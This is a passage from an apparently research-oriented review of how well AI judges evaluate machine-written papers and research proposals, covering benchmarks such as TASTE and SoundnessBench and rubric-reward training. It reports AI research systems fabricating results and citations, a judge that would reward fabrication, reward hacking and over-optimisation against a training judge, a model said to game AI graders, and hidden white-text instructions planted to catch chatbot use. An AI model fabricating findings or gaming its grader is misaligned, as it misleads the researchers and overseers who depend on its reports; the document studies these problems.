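Balanced accuracy has neither problem, and by that measure the Automated Reviewer and the human committee are about equal. The Automated Reviewer scored 66% on ICLR papers from 2025, which o4-mini could not have seen in training. However, the accepted papers in the data were final versions, while the rejected ones were original submissions, so some of the reviewer's accuracy may have come from detecting improvements that authors made after acceptance.

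In a smaller test, making the reviewer less lenient barely changed how well it distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones. Telling it to reject papers when uncertain cut the share of rejected papers it accepted from 45% to 18%, but raised the share of accepted papers it rejected from 15% to 41%. J, which is one minus the sum of these two error rates, therefore rose only from 0.40 to 0.41.

### Three papers at a human workshop

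The team also submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning, with the organisers' consent. Researchers picked these from 161 ideas, 30 experimental attempts and 37 drafts, but did not edit them. The workshop's reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which ones.

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned from the start. The other two fell short of acceptance. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, so one success in three is no better than an ordinary set of submissions would do, even though the three papers were heavily selected. The team's own reviewers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32%.

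With its usual prompt, the Automated Reviewer also rated all three papers below the conference standard. After the team recalibrated the prompt for a workshop, only the successful paper passed. That is encouraging, but picking one of the three at random would have given the same result a third of the time.

The successful paper tested a penalty meant to help a neural network generalise, and reported that it did not help. The team examined the code and found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, which makes the results unreliable. They also found the paper's description of the penalty unclear. The workshop reviewer who gave the paper a 7 described the penalty as acting on the network's hidden state, but the code applied it to the representation of the inputs. Human reviewers who see only the paper can miss such errors too, so matching their scores is a limited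 goal for a judge.

Another of the system's papers presented a rise in an error measure from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement". Yamada and colleagues write that the Automated Reviewer raised valid concerns about that paper but only partly identified its real shortcomings, which required knowledge of the subfield to recognize.

### Automated papers in 2026

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison since then in *FARS*. Their system wrote 166 machine-learning papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each, and they released all of them. Fifty-five volunteers with reviewing experience wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. They scored the papers on ICLR's 0-to-10 scale and could inspect each paper's code, logs and raw results. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public AI reviewer, scored 165 of the papers.

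| | AI reviewer | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.00 | 3.23 |
| Papers averaging 6 or more | 1.8% | 11.4% |

The AI reviewer gave higher scores on average than the human reviewers but scored fewer papers at or above the acceptance threshold of 6, so its scores were probably less spread out. The human figure of 11.4% is also weaker than it looks, because 14 of the 16 papers behind it had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviewers, only 2 averaged 6.

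Tang and colleagues do not report whether the AI and human reviewers ranked the papers alike, which would matter for training. They used the AI reviewer to compare FARS with six earlier systems. FARS came first, well ahead of the next best, at 4.13. But their human panel read only FARS papers, so the ranking is based only on the AI reviewer's scores. The tool's website, *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, reports that its scores correlated at 0.42 with one human reviewer's on ICLR 2025 reviews, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers. That test used ordinary conference submissions, so the result may not apply to papers produced by one automated system.

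Access to the code and logs let the human reviewers find problems that were hidden in the papers. They formally flagged integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers (28%). Fabricated results were reported in 21 reviews, and nonexistent methods or baselines in 22. A judge that reads only the finished paper has little chance of catching most of these problems. The flags were concentrated in weak papers, though. Of the reviews that gave a 0, 43.5% had a flag, compared with 2% of those that gave a 6.

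Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026), in *MLReplicate*, tested six automated research systems on questions from eight award-winning machine-learning papers. They sent the 37 usable manuscripts through the AI review process of ICAIS 2025, another conference for AI-written research, which accepted 10. Three human experts then read each accepted paper, knowing that AI had written it. The experts' average ratings for every system fell between reject and borderline reject, and 59% of their evaluations reported fabricated or unsupported claims.

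The AI and human overall ratings correlated at 0.29. Agreement was much better on soundness (0.77) and on the importance of the contribution (0.84), which might be a reason to score such qualities separately. But with only ten papers, the true overall correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. As at Agents4Science, the humans read only papers that the AI reviewers had accepted.

The human experts probably missed some fabrication too. CycleResearcher, one of the six systems, writes papers without running experiments, so any new experimental results it reports are invented. Yet the experts reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their evaluations of its papers, the lowest rate among the four systems with accepted papers.

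Similar average scores from AI and human reviewers can also hide problems. *Prompt-to-Paper* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer gave five automated bioinformatics papers an average of 7.39 out of 10, and one human reader gave them 7.0. The human reader still found every paper hard to read, and noted problems such as missing figures and fabricated or empty citations in the two lowest-scoring ones. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites independent evaluations that found wrong numbers and hidden methodological problems in automated papers, and a test in which entirely fabricated papers scored high enough for acceptance.

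Jr. AI Scientist reports the most worrying result for training. Its developers scored 18 of the system's papers with DeepReviewer, then chose the best ones by reading them and checking the code and results. For one of the three research topics, they chose a paper that had scored 6 over others that had scored 6.25 and 6.5, which contained more invented numbers and claims. The system had already revised its drafts in response to comments from other AI reviewers. The comparison covers only a handful of papers and relies on the developers' own judgment, but a policy rewarded with DeepReviewer's scores would have learned to prefer the papers with more fabrication.

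## Judging AI safety research proposals: the TASTE benchmark

The human reviewers who found fabrication in automated papers could inspect the code and raw results. A research proposal has no code or results yet, so whoever judges it has to guess whether the method will work and whether the findings would matter. But a good judge would be especially useful at this stage, because rejecting a weak proposal can save months of work.

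Models do much better when they can see results as they go. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model planned its next step from the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The results soon showed when an idea was bad, so the model could drop it. The models were also given the problems, so they didn't have to decide which were worth solving.

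### How the researchers' preferences became labels

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge research proposals without any results. The proposals are for AI safety research, which studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. For each pair of proposals, the model has to pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each of 45 questions, such as how to measure defences against attacks that no test covers. Model graders cut each set to 20, an AI agent with some human guidance chose three of those, and Opus 4.6 edited each one to 200–250 words. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored the 135 proposals from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (worthy of a full-time researcher).

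Four researchers, each working alone, scored the proposals for each question and stated their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked each researcher's preferences against those of the two people in the other pair. The table covers comparisons between proposals for the same question, where guessing would give 50%.

| Preferences included | Agreement with the other pair |
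|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |

Discussion did not improve agreement overall. It helped only where researchers ended up strongly confident, and the last row is based on fewer than 20 comparisons. In recordings of the discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, 21% from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, and 17% from somebody misreading the proposal.

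This is a problem for any judge of proposals, because GRPO compares several attempts at one task, and on most comparisons of that kind the experts' preferences did not predict other experts' preferences. Because reliable expert labels are scarce, another group trained its judge to predict citations instead.

To get more pairs, Baig and colleagues also compared proposals for different questions, using each researcher's scores. They kept pairs where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least 2 points apart, and let no proposal appear more than ten times. That left 92 pairs, 74 with proposals for different questions and 18 with proposals for the same question.

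Other researchers agreed with the recorded preference on an estimated 77% of pairs. The estimate is rough because often none of them had scored both proposals in a pair, so the calculation draws one researcher's score for each proposal. On the 50 pairs where one of them had scored both, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement.

### Model scores and the uncertainty around them

Baig and colleagues gave the models the researchers' instructions and asked for the probability that a particular researcher had preferred each proposal. They averaged the answers over both orders of the proposals, with and without the original question. They also asked the models for their own preferences, and separately removed the 40 pairs that involved the four most frequent proposals. The table gives the results for 7 of the 19 models.

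| | Predicting researchers, 92 pairs | Own preference, 92 pairs | Predicting researchers, 52 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 60% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 60% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 62% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 62% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 47% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 50% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 45% | 27% |
| Other researchers | 77% | | 70% |

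Fable 5 had the highest score on the main test, but 92 pairs leave a lot of room for luck. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n pairs is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) = 0.051

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side, from 50% to 70%. So Fable 5 might do little better than chance or nearly as well as the researchers. Halving the interval would take four times as many pairs. The true uncertainty is larger than the interval implies, because the pairs share proposals and one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels.

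Fable 5 also had the highest score of 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the highest score would be expected to be about 60%. The scores as a whole also look much like guessing. They average 52% with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, while guessing would give an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 5.2 points.

Some evidence suggests Fable 5 was doing more than that. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately. No other model improved in both tests. Fable 5's score also held up without the four frequent proposals, while Haiku 4.5's fell by 16 points.

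Fable 5 scores 17 points below the researchers, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 31 points if the two errors are independent. On the 52 pairs without the frequent proposals, the gap shrinks to 8 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. TASTE is fairly good evidence that most current models judge these proposals badly, but weaker evidence of how far the best model trails people.

### Scores below chance

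In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran TASTE with newer models. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance. A model that guessed would score under 45% about one time in six, so a score modestly below chance could be bad luck.

But the original results suggest that something besides luck can lower scores. On the 52 pairs without the frequent proposals, 13 of the 19 models scored below 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 27%, or about 14 of the 52 pairs. Random guessing would produce a score that low less than once in a thousand tries. A model that reliably picks the proposal researchers dislike is responding to some real difference between the two proposals, but judging it the opposite way from researchers.

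One such difference is how closely a proposal answers the question. The instructions told researchers to ignore this, since every proposal answered its question well enough. The models read the same instructions, but Baig and colleagues counted this as the main factor in 42% of the models' justifications when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% for other pairs. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 points.

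Even Fable 5 seems to have done badly on pairs drawn from a single question, which are the pairs most like a GRPO group. Baig and colleagues report that it was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that span two questions (51 pairs) and 60% of all 92 pairs (55 pairs). If both figures come from the same runs, it got only about 4 of the 18 single-question pairs right. Random guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time.

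Filtering may also have lowered every model's score. Opus 4.6 graded and filtered the proposals repeatedly before any researcher saw them, which removed most of those that a language model could easily recognise as weak. The remaining differences in quality would tend to be ones that models miss. If so, TASTE understates how well models would judge an unfiltered batch. But its scores may be a fair guide to how well a judge would do late in a policy's training, when the policy no longer produces proposals that the judge can recognise as weak.

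There is a more speculative explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) considers it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Such a model might also choose the proposals an AI grader would prefer. However, this is one person's impression of the model in general use and doesn't concern research proposals.

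### Too little time and information?

One objection to TASTE is that its conditions limited how well both the researchers and the models could judge proposals. The researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for each batch of 15 proposals, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models had no web search and explained each choice in about 100 words. A 250-word proposal leaves out most of what a supervisor would ask about. Some of the researchers' mistakes were also avoidable, since in 9% of disagreements one researcher did not know the relevant earlier work.

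The objection is fair for the labels, which record experts' quick impressions, and a model that disagrees with them could occasionally be right. It matters less for training rewards, because a judge that has to score tens of thousands of outputs will also have little time for each.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because the researchers could talk to a colleague and the models could not. Before discussion, researchers agreed only 53% of the time on proposals for the same question, which is no better than the models did overall. A reasoning model can work through opposing arguments on its own, given a large enough reasoning budget. Extra effort did help Fable 5, but it did not reliably help the other models, so a lack of thinking time can't be the whole problem. Having several models debate each pair would be an inexpensive way to test whether discussion helps them.

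### SoundnessBench: a larger test with a clearer error

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers many more proposals but a narrower question, whether the planned experiments could test the hypothesis at all. This question leaves out novelty and importance, so it should be easier to answer from a proposal alone.

They started from 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026 and kept those whose reviewers were confident and gave similar marks for soundness. They labeled papers with an average mark of 3 or more as sound and those with 2 or less as unsound, and dropped the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro then turned each paper into a proposal, keeping the original wording where possible but removing the results. They discarded any proposal if the paper supported fewer than 70% of its claims. This left 641 sound and 458 unsound proposals.

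Twelve models marked each proposal as sound or unsound, first with a standard prompt and then with a strict one that told them to reject unless the case was clearly strong. J is again the share of good proposals accepted minus the share of bad ones accepted.

| Judge and prompt | Sound proposals accepted | Unsound proposals accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 0.18 |
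| Average of 12 models, strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 74.6% | 35.4% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 97.2% | 71.8% | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 66.4% | 27.8% | 0.39 |

With the standard prompt, the models typically erred by approving flawed designs. The strict prompt mostly replaced false approvals with false rejections, and average J barely changed. It did help some models, including Opus 4.6, which had approved so many designs under the standard prompt that its verdicts obscured much of its ability to distinguish good designs from flawed ones. GPT-5.4 rejected everything under the strict prompt, which would make it useless as a reward.

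The labels come from ICLR reviewers who saw the finished papers, so a low soundness score may reflect poor execution of a good plan, which no judge could detect from the proposal. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers label 327 of the proposals without seeing any results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers labeled unsound, so hindsight explains at most part of the 74.0%. However, each of the 327 proposals had only one expert label, and TASTE shows how much experts can disagree about a proposal.

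These results convert into accuracy on pairs. If a judge rates one sound and one unsound proposal and flips a coin whenever it gives both the same verdict, it picks the sound one with probability (1 + J) / 2. That is 59% for the average model with the standard prompt and about 70% for the best model and prompt. Accuracy within a GRPO group would probably be lower, because these figures come from proposals at the two ends of the scale and from different papers.

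### Training on a judge that is right 60% of the time

Suppose a judge compares two proposals, and training pushes the policy one step towards the winner's traits and away from the loser's. If the judge is right with probability p, the average push towards the better proposal is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

At 60% accuracy this is 0.2, a fifth of what a perfect judge would give. At 77% it is 0.54.

Over n comparisons with independent errors, the weak push towards quality adds up in proportion to n, while the noise grows only with the square root of n, so the chance that the better proposal wins most of the comparisons rises quickly.

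| Comparisons | Chance that a 60% judge is right in most of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

It takes about 96 comparisons at 60% accuracy, or about 10 at 77%, for the expected push to be twice as large as the noise. A training run makes many thousands of comparisons, so a 60% judge would be slow but usable if its errors were random.

Now suppose that they aren't. In half of all pairs, one proposal opens by restating the question, which is unrelated to its quality. The judge always prefers that proposal, so it is right half the time in those pairs. It is right 70% of the time in the remaining pairs, so its overall accuracy is 60%. Over 1,000 comparisons, the two kinds of judge would produce these results.

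| | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Better proposal wins / loses | 600 / 400 | 600 / 400 |
| Net push towards quality | +200 | +200 |
| Restated question wins / loses | about 250 / 250 | 500 / 0 |
| Net push towards restating the question | about 0 | +500 |

Training with the second judge reinforces quality, but it reinforces restating the question two and a half times as strongly. Both judges are 60% accurate, so comparing their accuracy doesn't show this problem.

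This preference would do little harm. Once every proposal restated the question, the preference would no longer decide any comparisons, and the judge would be right 70% of the time. A preference for ambitious promises would be worse, because the policy could keep promising more until its proposals promised more than the experiments could deliver.

TASTE contains examples of judging errors that a policy can and can't exploit. Reversing the order of two proposals moved some models' probabilities by up to 25 points. This bias is easy to correct because the policy can't choose where its proposal appears and the judge can look at both orders. But the policy controls how closely its proposal sticks to the question, so it could exploit a judge's preference on that point, and asking the same judge again would only repeat the preference.

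## Research plans trained on rubrics taken from published papers

The models in TASTE and SoundnessBench had little information beyond the proposal. Judging is easier when the judge also knows what a successful study of the same problem needed, and published papers record that. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used papers to produce both the problems and the rubrics for *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. The team, most of it at Meta, trained a language model to turn a research goal into a plan that a researcher could follow. People still choose the goal, so the judge never has to decide whether a question is worth asking.

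### From a paper to a training task

Llama-4-Maverick, a Meta model, read each paper and described up to three insights that were new to it. For each insight, it wrote a research goal describing the situation in which the researchers needed the insight, including their constraints but no unnecessary hints. It also wrote 15 criteria that any good plan for the goal should meet. Its instructions ruled out criteria about results, which nobody could predict, and about minor details of the paper's own solution.

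The same model, given the paper and the criteria, then wrote a reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 cut the 15 criteria to ten, scored the goal, the criteria and the solution, and kept the best candidate from each paper.

The resulting dataset, ResearchPlanGen, covers three fields. The machine-learning part has 6,872 training goals from NeurIPS and ICLR papers and 685 test goals from other papers at those conferences. The arXiv part has 6,573 training goals and 1,496 test goals from preprints in eight quantitative subjects. The medical part comes from open-access journal papers. The arXiv test papers appeared in August and September 2025, after the release of the model the team trained, so it can't have memorised them.

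### Grading with criteria that the policy cannot see

The policy started as Qwen-3-30B, an open-weight model, and received only the goal. The judge, a frozen copy of the same model, also received the ten criteria and the reference solution.

A model can usefully grade plans written by a copy of itself, even though both start with the same knowledge, because the judge sees criteria that are hidden from the policy. For example, one goal in the test set asks for a system that improves the documentation of software tools for the language models that use them. Its criteria require the system to have a rule for when to stop editing. The policy has to think of that rule unprompted, while the judge only has to check whether the plan includes one. The criterion also provides information from a finished study, which neither copy of the model had worked out for itself.

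The judge checked each criterion against seven general guidelines. The relevant part of the plan had to:

- cover everything in the criterion
- be specific about how to do it
- have no overlooked flaws
- justify its choices
- avoid wasted cost and effort
- raise no ethical problems
- be consistent with the rest of the plan

The judge listed the guidelines that the plan broke, and the criterion counted as met only if that list was empty. Small models tended to be too lenient, so the judge also had to list the plan's weaknesses before marking anything. Hidden criteria specify what the judge should look for, but they help much less with some of these guidelines than with others, because the judge still has to decide for itself whether a step is flawed or wasteful.

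### The reward and a worked example

The reward is the usual rubric score with equal weights, less a penalty:

reward = criteria met / number of criteria − penalty

The penalty is 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words or lacks the required tags, and 0 otherwise. A 751-word plan that meets every criterion therefore earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a plan that meets no criteria but incurs no penalty.

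Goel and colleagues added the 750-word limit because plans grew much longer in early runs. A longer plan has more chances to touch on each criterion, and language-model judges tend to favour long answers anyway. The limit applies only to the final plan, so the policy can reason at length before writing it. The policy can also still pack more components into the 750 words.

For the tool-documentation goal, three stronger models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) graded a plan from the starting model and one from the trained model. The table shows how many of the three marked each criterion as met.

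| Criterion, shortened | Stated in the goal? | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs no manual work | yes | 1 | 3 |
| Updates documentation from the models' use of tools | yes | 3 | 3 |
| Fixes inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate text | yes | 1 | 3 |
| Handles many tools without much more computing | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps up as tools change | yes | 3 | 3 |
| Learns by trial and error | no | 0 | 3 |
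| Explores a diverse range of uses | no | 0 | 0 |
| Stops editing when successive versions converge | no | 0 | 0 |
| Handles complex parameters and errors | no | 0 | 1 |
| Works for different language models | no | 0 | 0 |

The reward would have risen from 0.4 to 0.6 by Claude's marks, and from 0.2 to 0.5 by those of either of the other judges. Half of the eight extra acceptances were for requirements already stated in the goal. For instance, the starting model's plan was presented as needing no human annotation but relied on a classifier trained on human-annotated edits, and two judges marked it down for the contradiction.

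The trained model's plan added a simulated user that tries out each tool and records what goes wrong, and all three judges were satisfied that this covered trial and error. The plan also gave every tool its own agent, supported by event streams, a monitoring system and a knowledge graph. No judge believed this setup would scale cheaply.

The criterion on the stopping rule shows a weakness of taking criteria from a single paper. The trained model's plan accepts an edit only if a test on live traffic shows a significant improvement, which is a reasonable guard against bad edits. The plan failed because the criterion requires comparing successive versions, as the reference solution does. The judges had some reason to fail it, since nothing in the plan ends the editing, but a plan with a different and equally good stopping rule could also have failed.

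### What the experts preferred

The team used human experts only once, after finishing development. Twenty-five machine-learning researchers, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compared plans from the starting model and the trained model for 100 test goals. Three experts judged each goal, and each had 45 minutes per goal, for a total of 225 hours. One annotator used a language model during a pilot, so the team added hidden instructions in white text to the guidelines to catch anyone who pasted the guidelines into a chatbot.

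| Question | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Addresses the requirements better | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Sounder investigation | 72.5% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, where 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes. This is good evidence that training on a judge's scores can improve research plans, because the experts had no part in the reward. In the conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, published at ICML in 2026, experts also preferred the trained model's plans to those of Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model, for 59.6% of goals.

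The experts were much less consistent about individual goals. All three agreed on 33 of the 100, choosing the trained model for 31 and the starting model for 2. If each expert had favoured the trained model 70% of the time, regardless of the goal, all three would have chosen it for about 34 goals (0.7³) and the starting model for about 3 (0.3³), which is close to the real counts. Tied scores could make this comparison less accurate, but there is little sign that the experts agreed on which particular plans were better, beyond their general preference for the trained model.

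The losses on clarity and feasibility fit the tool-documentation example. The experts noted that the starting model's plans were simpler but were often vague or broke a stated constraint, while the trained model's plans often included more rigorous evaluations.

After judging the plans, the experts also rated the criteria and considered 84% of them at least necessary for a good plan. This supports the extraction method, but it doesn't show that the lists were complete. A plan could meet ten necessary criteria and still fail for a reason that none of them covered.

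### How well the model judges agreed with the experts

GPT-5, Gemini and Claude also compared the plans, following the experts' guidelines, and their majority verdict matched the experts' majority on 69.2% of goals. Much of that agreement would have happened by chance, because both groups mostly preferred the trained model. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

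Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The reported kappa was 0.297, which, with observed agreement of 69.2%, implies chance agreement of about 56% ((0.692 − 0.562) / (1 − 0.562) ≈ 0.297). This is weak agreement, with a wide interval of about 0.1 to 0.5. GPT-5 alone did better, at 0.44, while Claude scored 0.08. But if the experts barely agreed with one another on individual goals, no judge could have agreed with them closely.

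The models were far stricter than the experts on individual criteria, though uniform strictness does no harm under GRPO. They accepted about a third of the criteria that experts marked as met and about 3% of those that experts marked as unmet, a gap (J) of about 0.3.

Training also raised the scores from both groups by about six percentage points. The experts marked 73.8% of criteria as met in the starting model's plans and 79.8% in the trained model's. On the full machine-learning test set, the three models' average rose from 25.6% to 31.4%, which is a larger relative improvement (23%) because it started from a much lower figure.

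When Goel and colleagues compared pairs of these three judges across many models' plans, the judges agreed far more on whether a plan covered everything in a criterion (kappa about 0.6) than on whether it avoided wasted cost and effort (kappa 0.17 to 0.25). Even frontier models disagree about what counts as wasteful, so a stronger training judge might not have fixed the problem with complexity.

### Which parts of the method mattered

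To compare versions of the method using less compute, the team trained a smaller model, Qwen-3-4B, and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade its plans for separate validation goals.

| Version | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.0% |
| Trained to imitate the reference solutions | 3.4% |
| GRPO with a 4-billion-parameter judge | 21.7% |
| The same, with no reference solution for the judge | 20.0% |
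| GRPO with the 30-billion-parameter judge | 23.3% |
| The same, free to move away from the starting model | 29.7% |
| Final method without the paper's criteria | 20.9% |
| Final method without the general guidelines | 19.8% |
| Final method without filtering the training data | 28.8% |

Training the model to imitate the reference solutions made it much worse. It picked up their style, down to their first word, and began to ignore requirements stated in the goal. The reference solutions were also poor examples to copy, because Llama-4-Maverick's summaries left out important details, and the solutions met only 24.1% of the criteria. GRPO used them only to help the judge, so the policy could outscore them.

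Moving to the larger judge made only a small difference, and the runs with it were also twice as long. Removing the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model helped more. That penalty can limit reward hacking, so removing it is a risk, but the team read the resulting plans and found no obvious hacking.

Both the paper's criteria and the general guidelines seem to have been essential, but this test favours the full method because it marks plans with the same combination of criteria and guidelines that the full method trains on. The team therefore also had models compare whole plans without the rubric. The full method still won 63.4% of comparisons against training on the guidelines alone and 69.1% against training on the paper's criteria alone. On feasibility, however, it won only 16.2% and 28.6%, respectively.

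### Over-optimisation after about 120 steps

The training judge's scores kept rising as the 30-billion-parameter policy trained. Scores from Claude, the held-out judge, also rose until about step 120, then began to diverge from the training judge's. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same pattern with their gold judge, and here it appeared with real research goals. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the training judge's scores. The team used the version from step 100 for its main results.

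Stopping at step 100 did not avoid every problem. The judge listed which guidelines a plan broke, so the team could track each one separately. On the guideline about cost and effort, Claude's marks got worse during training while the training judge's marks improved. The experts still found the plans from step 100 less feasible. An overall score can therefore keep improving after one aspect of the work has started to decline, and tracking each guideline is an easy way to notice this.

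Deciding when to stop training also depended on having a stronger judge that was not used in training. A company training its most capable model has no stronger model to use as a judge, and Goel and colleagues say human experts would have to do these checks instead.

### Transfer between fields

The team trained a separate model for each field and tested it on the other fields. The table gives the average share of criteria met according to GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. The table omits one result because the paper lists identical scores for arXiv training on two sets of goals, which is probably a copying error.

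| | Machine-learning goals | arXiv goals | Medical goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.6% | 27.3% | 39.6% |
| Trained on machine learning | 31.4% | 31.2% | 41.2% |
| Trained on arXiv | | 30.6% | 40.9% |
| Trained on medicine | 29.8% | 32.1% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5, not trained for this | 46.5% | 49.7% | 59.0% |

The team reports that training on medical data raised scores by 15% on machine-learning goals and 17.5% on arXiv goals. It improved scores on arXiv goals more than training on arXiv data did. The team suggests that arXiv preprints may be lower quality because nobody has reviewed them. The medical model also trained for 140 steps instead of 100.

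Medical papers contain little that would help with designing a neural network, so most of what transferred must be general. The model could have learned good planning habits, such as adding controls and explaining each step. It could also have learned a style that language-model judges reward in any field, since the seven guidelines were the same in every field.

Direct comparisons of whole plans give some support to the less flattering explanation. Claude gave the arXiv-trained model higher rubric scores than the starting model (27.9% against 24.1%), yet preferred its plans in only 29.3% of direct comparisons. GPT-5 preferred them in 55.9% and Gemini in 64.8%, so the average across the three judges was 50%. For the medical model, the average was 53%. Of the three judges, Claude agreed least with the machine-learning experts, which is a reason to give its preferences less weight. But experts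 compared plans only in machine learning, so in the other fields the evidence of improvement comes almost entirely from rubric scores.

### Untested plans and existing ability

Nobody carried out any of the plans, so experts who preferred the trained model's plans for their likely results were predicting those results. In TASTE, researchers' predictions about methods were a common source of disagreement. Goel and colleagues argue that expert preference is a useful measure for a system meant to assist people, who can remove unnecessary steps before starting. That argument is fair for brainstorming, but it gives weaker support for using the same reward to train a system that would carry out its own plans, where needless complexity costs money and gives more opportunities for error.

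They also say that the training may only elicit planning ability that the model already had. Several of their results support this. The improvement took only about 100 steps and carried over between unrelated fields. The largest gain among the other models they trained was for Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 4.9% to 18.5% of criteria met. They attribute this gain to training removing the model's initial vagueness. Researchers could test the idea by sampling many plans from the starting model and having experts pick out the best. If these were as good as the trained model's typical plan, training would mainly have made good plans more frequent.

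Eliciting an existing ability is still useful, but it limits how much the method could improve the policy. The criteria contain knowledge from finished studies, but that knowledge reaches the policy only as a single score per plan, and a low score doesn't show which criterion the plan missed.

### Later work on hidden criteria

In the tool-documentation example, half of the "hidden" criteria were already in the goal. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) checked how common this is by asking a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which criteria it could infer from the goal alone. It could infer 31.3% of the criteria in ResearchPlanGen's machine-learning part and 34.1% in the arXiv part. They argue that a policy can raise its reward on such criteria by paraphrasing the goal.

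The problem is probably smaller than those figures suggest. A plan has to meet the stated requirements, and the starting model's plans often didn't. Its tool-documentation plan earned only 8 of 15 possible acceptances on them. Criteria that every plan meets also have no effect under GRPO, which compares plans for the same task with each other. The danger is that the judge may accept plans that repeat a requirement persuasively without saying how to meet it.

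Wang and colleagues wrote their questions from only each paper's goal and background, and the reference answers from its methods and experimental design. The share of criteria that the model could infer fell to 3.7%. They also trained the model in two stages, both using the rubric. In the first, a copy of the model that could see the criteria acted as a teacher, and the policy learned to match the teacher's word-by-word predictions without seeing the criteria. This gives far more detailed feedback than one number per plan. The second stage was GRPO with the rubric as the reward.

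| Qwen3-8B | Average of five benchmarks | ResearchPlanGen, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.7 | 20.3 |
| Imitating reference answers | 32.8 | 17.9 |
| Teacher stage only | 35.8 | 23.2 |
| GRPO only | 35.9 | 20.8 |
| Both stages | 38.6 | 23.5 |

Imitation lowered the scores here as well. On ResearchPlanGen, almost all of the gain came from the teacher stage, and GRPO alone added only half a point. This may not be a fair test of GRPO, because these runs kept the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which had limited Goel and colleagues' policy. The best general models still scored much higher, with GPT-5.1 at 61.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 at 60.0.

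None of these comparisons shows that removing the inferable criteria caused the improvement. In the main test of the data, a model trained on PaperGym's tasks beat one trained on RubricHub Science, a different rubric dataset, by 58.1% to 28.2% in three-way comparisons that included the untrained model. The two datasets differ in many other ways, and the test didn't include a model trained on ResearchPlanGen. The results also depend heavily on one model's judgment, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote PaperGym's criteria, measured how many it could infer and graded the benchmark answers.

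Two other projects give the policy written feedback, which Goel and colleagues left to future work. In *EvoIdeator* (2026), the judge marks each requirement 0 or 1. For each 0, it must also quote the weak passage and suggest a specific revision.

In *DeepInnovator*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model comment on each draft of a research idea while a separate judge, which could see the real paper's idea, scored the drafts. The policy never sees the judge's reasoning, so it can't learn to repeat that reasoning. The reward is the improvement in score from each draft to the next, summed over all drafts. If the judge scores consistently, that sum equals the last draft's score minus the first's, so a policy could also increase its reward by starting with a worse draft.

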